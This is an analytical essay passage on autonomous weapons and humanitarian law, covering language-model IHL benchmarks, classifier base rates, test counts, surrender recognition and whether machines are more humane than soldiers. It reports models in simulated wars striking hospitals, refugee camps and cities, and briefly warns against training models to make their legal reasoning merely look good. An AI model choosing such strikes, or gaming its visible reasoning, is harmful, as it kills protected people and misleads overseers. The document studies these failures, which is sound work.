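Researchers have recently tested general-purpose language models directly on IHL, and the models score well when the task is to recognise a rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for 20 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, and the small Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%.

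However, these questions are fairly easy. In one, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so the model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive, the question that divided the experts in the proportionality experiment. Versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini also drafted the questions, though people checked the answers against the source documents.

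Models do worse when they have to act. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had language models play six countries in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on a refugee camp, a hospital and a residential city. Over 30 simulations per model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in about 67% of them, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in about 17%.

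Such strikes were a small share of all actions, with LLaMA-3.1 averaging 3.47 per simulation out of a possible 252. But the principle of distinction prohibits every one of them, so a low average does little to excuse them. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This is consistent with errors compounding over a long run, although an escalating war could produce the same pattern.

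Across the two tests, GPT-4o picked out the correct legal rule about 95% of the time but bombed civilian targets in a third of its simulated wars. The tasks were different, and playing the leader of a country is not the same as guiding a drone. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat a high score on legal questions as evidence of lawful conduct. Scores also fall on harder legal tasks. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning about human rights law, including proposals for remedies, and found overall accuracy between 34% and 58%.

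Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed targeting test, *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. The scenarios included human shields, protected sites and proportionality problems. The table shows how often the recommendations complied with IHL and how often the models refused to answer.

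| Model | Complied with IHL | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The large models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that failed to identify a legal constraint tended to break it, which suggests that much of the problem is that they overlook the law.

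The three smallest models are the most relevant to a cheap drone that has lost its radio link, because the drone has to run the model on its own computer. Li and colleagues ran these models on a gaming laptop, which is much more powerful than the small computers that Ukrainian experts found in Russian drones. The models took 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Engineers can make a model smaller and faster by storing its internal numbers less precisely, but at the lowest precision tested, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%.

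Li and colleagues also deleted parts of each scenario and scored the tactical quality of the models' recommendations from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When they instead replaced 40% of the facts with contradictory reports, it scored 0.48. The models rarely became more cautious. If the text still gave troop numbers but no longer contained facts about nearby civilians, they often just compared the troop numbers. IHL requires nearly the opposite, since under Additional Protocol I attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

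The exact ranking is uncertain, partly because the three language models that scored the answers, using checklists from military law experts, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, judges using the checklists agreed with human experts between 85% and 93% of the time. The 3.5-point gap between the top two models is therefore too small to mean much, but the gap of more than 35 points between the large and small models is meaningful. Companies have released stronger models since these tests in January and February 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

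Written reasoning raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 points in the five models that offered it. As a simple safeguard, Li and colleagues suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This is worth doing, but Google's result is a reason not to train the model to make the list look good.

Refusals are a poor safeguard by comparison. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less often when it answered. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), which studied how models refuse requests that would violate IHL, found that a standard safety instruction improved their explanations in most cases, but technical language and requests for computer code still exposed weaknesses. Refusing to answer is also different from holding fire, because designers still have to decide what a weapon does when its software declines to give a verdict.

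Shoker and Dorsey point out that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. They also argue that static tests reveal little about how a system behaves under the pressure of a military operation. They want evaluators to test the whole system, including its data, its operators and the pace of its use. They are writing about decision-support systems, but their argument is at least as strong for a weapon with no human in or on the loop, because nobody is there to catch its errors.

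### From a written case to a scene

All of these tests describe situations in words, so somebody has already stated that a building is a hospital, that the people inside are civilians, or that a soldier has surrendered. Even the WARBENCH scenarios with missing facts present the remaining facts in sentences. Johns and colleagues state that their questions do not measure uncertainty from sensors and that high scores are not evidence of readiness for autonomous use. A drone receives patches of light and heat, and it can apply learned rules, like Arkin's written ones, only to what its software has recognised in them.

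*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how a language model might combine feeds from many sensors and write a summary, such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area", for other parts of the system to use. If a radar measured a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera measured one at 38, the model could infer that both had detected the same vehicle. It could also search for a hostage by looking for a bit of blue clothing in several videos. Davidovic describes likely designs and has not tested one, but the concern about them is reasonable, because the software would be interpreting the scene and the people who relied on its summary would have little chance to notice a mistake.

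A summary also leaves things out. "Armed man moving towards friendly position" could accurately describe the limping man, but it omits his limp and becomes false when he drops his rifle a second later. Engineers could avoid written summaries by training a model directly on video, but they would then need labelled videos of surrender, injury and confusion, and the scores from written tests would no longer apply.

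Suppose 1,000 soldiers surrender to drones. The vision software describes 900 of them correctly and the other 100 as armed fighters. A language model then makes the right legal decision for 99% of the descriptions it receives. It wrongly approves attacks on 9 of the 900. It also approves attacks on 99 of the other 100, which would be the right decision if the descriptions were true. The drones therefore attack 108 people who have surrendered. If engineers made the legal judgment perfect but did not improve the vision software, the drones would still attack 100.

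## Testing whether a trained weapon is reliable enough

The error rates in the last example were invented, and a commander would need measured ones. Someone also has to decide how low the rates must be, because IHL sets no numerical limit.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, describes three possible standards for recognising surrender. A weapon could be required to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He doesn't choose between them, but he thinks people who judge weapons by their consequences should accept the first, while those who think surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked should demand at least the second. Any of the three standards requires a way to show that the weapon meets it.

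### How many flagged people are lawful targets

Suppose a drone films 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are lawful targets. Its classifier, the software that sorts people into targets and non-targets, correctly identifies 95% of the lawful targets and 98% of everyone else. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 lawful targets, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 people, or about 20. Only about half of the 39 people it flags are lawful targets.

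*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula for systems that search a population for a few people:

Share of flagged people who are lawful targets = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here π is the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everyone in the weapon's view, s is the share of lawful targets it flags, and q is the share of other people it wrongly flags. In the town, the result is 0.49. If half the people in view were lawful targets, as they might be near a trench, the same classifier would be right about 98% of the time when it flagged someone. To reach 99% in the town, it would have to avoid flagging about 99.98% of the people who are not targets.

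A second look helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. If they were, and the drone attacked only people it had flagged twice, it would still flag 18 lawful targets and would wrongly flag fewer than one person on average. But a man carrying a spade that looks like a rifle will probably look the same in the next image. If the drone instead attacks after any single match, each extra look adds another chance of error. Someone it looks at ten times, with an independent 2% chance of a false match each time, has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged.

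The limping man starts out as one of the 19 correct matches. If he drops his rifle and raises his hands, he becomes one of the people the drone must not attack, but the 98% figure is a poor estimate of his chance of being cleared because it averages over people who are mostly easy to clear, such as children and shoppers. Suppose 10 of the 980 are soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded. The classifier could wrongly flag all 10, plus about 10 of the other 970, and still clear 98% overall. Testers therefore have to measure the error rate for people who are hors de combat separately.

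The calculation also assumes that the classifier identifies lawful targets, but this drone's classifier detects rifles, so even a perfect one would flag a farmer carrying a rifle to guard his sheep. Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, argued in 2019 that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures and location.

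### How many trials it takes

Suppose a government wants to show, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The government needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

It therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. A standard of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

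Even a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. At that rate in the town, the drone would still wrongly flag about one person for every 19 lawful targets.

An army can probably run 3,000 trials of a gun against target drones, but 3,000 independent surrenders are much harder to stage. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment, operators or a continuous run. Suppose 30 actors each surrender 100 times in the same field. If the results for each actor have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction gives the number of independent trials that these are worth:

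3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

A run of 275 trials with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 90. Testing with more actors in more places would help more than repeating the same scenes.

Testers must also draw the trials at random from the situations the weapon will meet, so that the trials are representative. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that existing test cases often do not match the conditions of use. Because labelled test data take a long time to collect, it recommends combining them with simulations. A simulator can produce thousands of surrenders in fog or at night, but the simulated soldiers will surrender only in ways its designers thought of.

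### What armies and companies have measured

The performance figures published in 2025 and 2026 mostly measure how often weapons hit their targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The rate rose largely because the drones no longer need a steady radio link or a skilled pilot. This is a large military gain, but the success rate does not measure whether the drones chose the right targets. CSIS also reports that target recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres.

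*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a 2026 trial of AI guidance from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. To measure distinction, testers would also need to put civilian vehicles on the road and count how often the drones targeted one. The ministry reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but this could be because the army flew ten times as many of these drones. It also says that a human still decides on each strike.

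Other results are easy to misread. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that an interceptor that shot down a Russian Shahed drone had automated 95% of the engagement. That figure is the share of the process the machine carried out, not its accuracy. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target using a map drawn by a person. A single success is weak evidence of reliability. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/k) on the success rate after k successes in a row, with 95% confidence. For one success, that bound is 5%.

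None of these figures is a rate of false matches for people, and combat is a bad place to measure one. The bodies found after the Ukrainian "Terminator Mode" test, for example, could not show whether any of the dead was already wounded or trying to surrender when a drone struck.

A weapon that recognises its target correctly can still kill the wrong people if it hits something else on the way, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did. The ICRC therefore wants reviewers to consider the target profile, the sensors, the software that triggers the strike and the accuracy of the strike. If each of these works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole weapon works about 96% of the time.

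### Why test results do not carry over to war

Even 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim about reliability only in conditions like those tested. *Physical AI* points out that such statistical bounds do not establish that a system is robust to distribution shift, when conditions differ from those it was trained or tested on. A drone tested over dry fields in summer may encounter soldiers in white camouflage in January, or a town where half the buildings have collapsed since the engineers collected their images.

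Footage from real combat can narrow the gap. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military AI. The footage covers varied weather and terrain, but it goes out of date. CSIS reports that recognition models need continuous new data as the enemy gets better at evading them.

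The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of the autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. At first this only protects the tanks. Engineers then update the software to recognise tanks covered in tyres, but the earlier test results don't apply to the new version, which might also mistake a farm trailer loaded with old tyres for a tank.

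An enemy who adapts also undermines the calculation, which assumes a fixed failure rate. An enemy who finds a situation in which the weapon fails will create it again, so a flaw that would appear once in 10,000 random trials could appear every day. The assumption is reasonable for weather, because fog does not become more frequent when a sensor works poorly in it.

Armies want AWS partly because they can keep working when radio links are jammed. But jamming can still disrupt satellite navigation, causing a drone to stray outside the area its commander assessed. It can also cut any link the user relies on to stop the drone. The ICRC also cites hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that AWS are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

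Learned models make it harder to plan for such failures. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat because of some pattern it learned in training. A person who reviews the video before anyone acts can see that there is no weapon, but nobody checks when the same software controls an AWS. Its users may also be unable to set limits to prevent the mistake, because they don't know it could happen. More testing can expose some of these errors, but only in situations that somebody thought to test.

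### Surrender and wounds

People who are surrendering or wounded are the hardest case. Sparrow argued in 2015 that surrender would be difficult for machines to recognise, probably for decades, because they were poor at identifying people's actions and even worse at identifying their intentions.

The first difficulty has become smaller as machine vision has improved. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) showed a standard program finding the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It rates such problems, including recognising basic signs of surrender, "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". However, most people who are out of the fight wear no marking. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that a weapon would have to recognise their condition from signs such as injuries and medical supplies in ordinary or infrared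 video.

Even when the picture is clear, a soldier's intention can be hard to recognise. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to let the enemy know. In Sparrow's analysis, the soldier also intends to make the signal so plain that it would be unreasonable to miss it. Which signals are plain enough depends on the place and the kind of unit. The ICRC notes that even the white flag has no agreed meaning. Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. An engineer labelling images of white flags would have to choose between these two meanings.

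Wounded people may give no signal, or a misleading one. The ICRC's examples include a soldier who lies unconscious, one who gestures incoherently in pain, and one who moves towards the enemy to get medical care. A drone could misclassify the last as an attack.

A weapon that recognises surrender well is also easy to exploit. Soldiers could raise their hands until the drone left and then go back to fighting. IHL prohibits perfidy, which includes feigning surrender to attack an enemy who trusts it, but a drone would still have to judge whether the gesture was sincere. Sparrow also describes soldiers who surrender to a drone in good faith but may eventually be entitled to fight again because no troops come to take them prisoner. The other side might then start to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick.

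The base-rate calculation applies here too. Suppose drones find 1,000 armed fighters, of whom 20 are surrendering. The software recognises 95% of the surrenders and wrongly classifies 2% of the other fighters as surrendering. The drones spare 19 people who are surrendering and about 20 who are not, and attack one person who is surrendering. A commander who finds that half the reported surrenders are false may ask for a stricter setting. If that setting reduced the false reports from about 20 to 2 but recognised only 70% of the real surrenders, the drones would attack 6 people who were surrendering instead of 1.

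Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones operated by people. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a soldier pleaded by gesture with a drone above him. Its Ukrainian crew, who were watching the video, decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. This is good evidence that someone can surrender to a machine in the air, but not that the machine could have recognized his surrender on its own.

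Sparrow considers giving soldiers electronic beacons that would signal surrender to any AWS. This could work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but he thinks it implausible that every infantry soldier would carry one, let alone every insurgent. Beacons would also solve the problem only if AWS could ignore all other signals, which would leave a man with a broken beacon unable to surrender even with both hands in the air.

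The time between launch and impact also matters. Some torpedoes can run for about forty minutes, and a ship might surrender in that time. Sparrow would call the ship's destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the person who fired had checked the target. He is more worried about weapons that search for a long time and may attack a target no one had singled out. The drone that found the limping man after seventy minutes is one of these, because nobody could have checked before launch whether he was surrendering.

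*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more favourable to modern AWS and describes them as a step towards less brutal warfare, despite their "very real limitations". That may be true of weapons that attack vehicles and missiles. For weapons that attack people, the ICRC warns that using systems unable to recognise a clear surrender could amount to denying quarter, especially if an army used them in swarms. This argument is stronger against large numbers of searching drones than against a single shell, because an army that launches many drones can expect some of them to find people who are already out of the fight.

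### What a legal review can check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state decides how to review its own weapon, and no outside body has to approve the result. Only a handful of states are known to carry out such reviews.

The United States is not a party to the protocol but has long had its own review process. According to the Lieber Institute article, its lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider whether its use needs restrictions and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

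Lawyers reviewing an AWS can check that the target profile describes something lawful to attack, and that the test results cover the places where the army expects to use the weapon. They can approve it for use at sea while rejecting it for use in towns, but they cannot approve each future strike, because proportionality depends on facts that do not exist yet. The law also doesn't specify what rate of false matches makes a weapon indiscriminate, so two states could review the same test results and reach different conclusions.

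The ICRC argues that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon works, and that a state must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. Repeating the review is already difficult when engineers retrain the software between missions. A team that could stage 50 independent surrenders a day would need 60 days to stage 3,000. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing the previous version. In the scenario with the tyres, an army might want a new version within hours.

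The Lieber Institute article, by two US Army officers, proposes letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, giving regional commands more authority to approve changes, and creating a faster central board. It also suggests defining more strictly which changes require a new review. These measures would speed up the legal opinion but not the trials it depends on. Without new trials, a lawyer at the front would be approving software with an unknown error rate.

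The review cannot establish the reliability of a weapon that keeps learning after its release. Once the weapon changes, it is no longer the version that passed the tests, and the new version has not been tested. If 100 drones learn separately, the army soon has 100 different systems. Lundgren and Wood conclude that systems able to learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required before armed forces may field a weapon. The objection is weaker if the weapon learns only how far to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, since that does not change what it attacks. Some proposals would limit learning to improvements of this kind.

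### Ships, radars and the open sea

The case for testable AWS is much better in narrow settings, mainly because the base rate of lawful targets is higher. Suppose the classifier from the town has the same error rates at sea, where 950 of the 1,000 objects it detects are lawful targets. It flags about 903 of those targets and 1 of the other 50 objects, so more than 99.8% of the objects it flags are lawful targets. This share is higher than over the town only because there are far fewer civilians for the classifier to mistake for targets.

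The targets are also easier to recognise. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. A weapon that targets soldiers' utility trucks could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Submarines and tanks also remain military objects while the weapon is active.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that older defensive weapons are easier to predict because they have simple, fixed target profiles, such as projectiles in the sky. Their users are also close enough to notice a change in the surroundings and switch them off. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) says that existing air defences with autonomous modes generally use simple written rules, and that learned target recognition would make them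 less predictable. An army that replaced those rules with a learned model could therefore lose some of the reliability that made the older weapons acceptable.

Surrender is also less of a problem in these settings. A missile cannot surrender, and a submarine's crew can do so by surfacing and flying a white flag. Sparrow cites the American CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo only at submarines under water and so had very little chance of hitting one that had surrendered. Tank crews usually surrender by reversing the turret, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, which he thinks a machine might learn to recognise. He thinks the most promising solution is to confine AWS to such roles, although this would rule out many of the missions armies want them for.

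Armies can try to create a narrow setting on land by clearing everyone from an area. Article 36 objects that people who stay behind may have to prove they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are targets. This objection is serious wherever people are too old, sick or frightened to leave.

A narrow target profile is not enough to protect civilians if the surroundings are crowded. A radar is military by nature and gives off a distinctive signal, so a drone could learn to find one very reliably. If the enemy puts the radar on the roof of an apartment building, the drone will identify it correctly but may still kill the families below.

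## Whether machines could be more humane than soldiers

Under the lowest of Sparrow's three standards, a weapon only has to recognise surrender as well as soldiers actually do. Soldiers make many mistakes, and some mistreat people they know to be protected. An AWS that often failed might still treat people more humanely than the troops it replaced. Some critics would still object, because no human could decide at the last moment to spare someone.

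### Machines without fear or anger

Arkin made the best-known case for machines. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first to survive. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is more certain, even if the enemy may destroy it. It also doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller calls this absence of negative emotions one of the most compelling arguments for autonomous weapons.

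The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues from the purpose of the law. In *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not state the organisation's own position, he asks whether IHL requires the "best protections possible" for victims of war or only the "best protections humanly possible". On the first view, a weapon linked to sensors throughout a crowd would comply better than a soldier if it correctly told fighters from civilians more often, even though no human applied the rule. Heller goes further, because he thinks the Article 57 duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians would oblige a state to use an AWS that could reduce civilian harm.

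Jensen's argument avoids some of the disagreement over proportionality. If two attacks achieve the same military result and one kills fewer civilians, hardly anyone will prefer the other. But this comparison doesn't show whether the military result of either attack justifies the civilian deaths. Jensen accepts that his argument also depends on test results, and the trials published so far mostly measure whether drones hit vehicles.

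There is much more evidence about people. Lena Trabucco and Heller argued in 2022 that the debate over autonomous weapons tends to play down human limitations, according to Shany and Shereshevsky's law review article *Programmed to Obey* (2025). Heller has since collected psychological studies to support the point. In one, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In others, simulated combat impaired the thinking of experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have.

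In the study closest to the problem of surrender, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. When the researchers made the officers anxious, the share of wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20%. The researchers took this to mean that the officers shot about one in five surrendering suspects. The hypothetical drones that recognised 95% of surrenders would do much better, but nobody has shown that real drones can do so.

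The effect of stress on moral judgment is less certain than its effect on shooting. *Battlefield ethics training*, an article on military field exercises, cites research in which tired people were worse at noticing that a decision raised a moral issue. But in at least one study, lack of sleep made moral decisions slower without making them worse.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin and others have also relied on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Army mental-health experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 and, for the first time in such a survey, asked about ethical conduct. About 10% of the troops reported mistreating non-combatants, defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging or destroying Iraqi property. *Mental Health Advisory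 Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) adds that soldiers were nearly twice as likely to do this if they were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental-health problem.

The answers about attitudes were worse. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, according to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. According to Jelinek's *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (2007), a little more than half of soldiers and less than half of Marines said they would report a comrade who had killed or wounded an innocent civilian.

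The sample does not represent the whole force because the Army chose the units that had seen the most combat. This matters less for Arkin's argument, since autonomous weapons would be most likely to replace those troops. People also tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true rate of mistreatment may have been higher than 10%.

Attitudes are a poor guide to conduct, however. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. This can't be entirely right, since 10% admitted mistreatment, but it is probably true of most. If 10% of the soldiers had mistreated someone, and all of them came from the 53% who did not agree about dignity and respect, about 81% of that group (43 of every 53) would still have reported no mistreatment.

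The survey also measured the wrong acts for a comparison with AWS. Part of it covered acts such as kicking people or smashing furniture during a house search, and a drone would have a perfect record on these only because it cannot do that part of a soldier's job. The main danger from an AWS is that it kills someone it should have spared, and the 10% figure does not include killings.

Anger explains less of the misconduct than Arkin's argument might suggest. Suppose half the troops were very angry and were twice as likely as the others to mistreat someone. An overall rate of 10% would then mean about 13% among the angry and 7% among the rest. If anger caused the whole difference, calming everyone down would lower the overall rate to about 7%. The remaining cases would have other causes, such as poor leadership, contempt for Iraqis or a belief that the mistreatment was necessary.

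Some of these causes can be addressed without replacing the soldiers. The survey team recommended ethics training, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, covers strategies to improve it. Heller is pessimistic, citing US and Canadian military research which found that training does little to remove biases in soldiers' judgment, especially under time pressure. But much of this research concerns errors in reasoning, which are not usually why a soldier kicks a prisoner. Better sergeants might prevent such abuse even if training can't improve how soldiers estimate probabilities.

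Soldiers' record also varies a lot between deployments. *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* reports that 294 of 2,299 US soldiers with earlier deployments (13%) felt responsible for a non-combatant's death during one of those deployments. For a later deployment, 80 of 4,645 did (under 2%). The earlier figure may cover several tours per soldier, and neither figure shows that the killings were unlawful. But with differences this large, whether an AWS looks better than soldiers could depend on which war is used for the comparison.

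Together, these studies are good evidence against comparing machines with an ideal soldier who is always calm and humane. They do not show that machines would do better, because none of them tested a machine. A fair test would put soldiers and weapon software in the same situations, including encounters with people who are surrendering. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), imagines a version of this test in which experts try to tell from the results of attacks which ones a machine carried out. He considers machines acceptable on this count if they consistently match or outperform people, and he admits that human compliance with IHL is "appallingly low".

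### The freedom to spare

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers, but they still object to the weapons. Their objection starts from the fact that international humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to.

Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier, presumably carrying a message, left his trench and ran along the top of it in full view. He was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

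The philosopher Michael Walzer retells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with others about soldiers who spared an enemy who was bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. Killing these men would have been lawful, but Walzer thinks the refusals to shoot reflect something central to the rules of war, because the soldiers recognised that the enemy's life was worth as much as their own.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that a machine lacks "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A soldier can put down the gun out of pity, even when the order is justified. Leveringhaus accepts that mercy may sometimes be wrong, for example toward a genocidal militia on its way to a massacre, but he wants to keep a human at the point of attack so that mercy remains possible.

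Shany and Shereshevsky focus more on a soldier's ability to choose than on compassion. A soldier might spare someone out of compassion, on principle or on a whim, so neither side can be sure that a killing will happen while a person controls the weapon. They argue that replacing that person with an autonomous weapon fixes the outcome, and that an army that has used force selectively may then begin to use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

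This last step is too quick. A commander can give an AWS a narrower target profile than the law requires, or not launch it at all, so the army can still forgo attacks that the law permits. But the commander has to choose before anyone knows that a particular soldier is holding up his trousers. The army therefore loses the chance to respond to a particular person, as Orwell did.

Two objections to replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons need different replies. The first is that people whom a soldier would have spared will die. The second is that the freedom to spare is valuable in itself, even if nobody uses it.

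The argument about outcomes depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose soldiers facing 1,000 enemy fighters spare 20 out of mercy, kill the other 980, and kill 50 civilians by mistake. Drones in their place would kill all 1,000 fighters and 10 civilians. Most people would probably prefer the second result, with 20 more fighters killed but 40 fewer civilians.

But drones are cheap and don't get tired, so an army might attack far more often. If it attacked 5,000 fighters with drones at the same error rate, it would kill 50 civilians, as many as the soldiers did, and about five times as many fighters. A more accurate weapon can therefore make a war deadlier. Human discretion limits killing partly because people don't attack everyone they could.

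Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large reduction in wartime suffering from AWS could outweigh their argument. They claim only that their argument raises the standard AWS must meet. This is reasonable, but they do not say how many civilian lives AWS would have to save to outweigh the loss of the freedom to spare.

### Compassion and cruelty

Heller thinks people who defend human soldiers for their compassion overlook that soldiers can also be cruel. He believes intentional killings of civilians far outnumber acts of compassion towards them. One monitoring project he cites listed 20 places where someone was deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Compassion also doesn't protect civilians whom soldiers kill by mistake. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan.

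These figures on mistakes are a strong argument for better identification, whether by people or by machines. The figures on massacres are a weaker argument for AWS, because governments and armed groups order or tolerate many of the largest massacres, and their leaders would also control the machines. Replacing soldiers with AWS would remove the cruelty of enraged soldiers but not that of leaders who want civilians dead, and it would also remove the soldiers who might refuse those leaders' orders.

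Heller replies that engineers could program an AWS never to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even on a commander's orders. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to obey illegal orders than to disobey them. But a government could change the software, as it could with Arkin's governor, and one update would reach every drone. A government that relies on soldiers has to persuade or frighten many people, some of whom may refuse or talk about it afterwards.

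He also doubts that mercy towards enemy fighters is common, citing a statistic from Vietnam that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy during combat. But this is weak evidence about mercy, because a soldier who fires in most battles may still spare someone, and others may hold their fire out of terror.

When soldiers do show mercy, it can be a mistake. At Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying a spring day, unaware that he was exposed. They discussed shooting him but decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant was displeased, because the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that such a man might later kill prisoners or Jews, and that an army defending its country could lose if enough of its soldiers spared the enemy.

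This is a fair objection to treating every act of mercy as a gain. It doesn't show that mercy is usually harmful, because armies have tolerated occasional merciful acts without losing their wars. Leveringhaus also thinks such acts are unlikely to stop an army from functioning.

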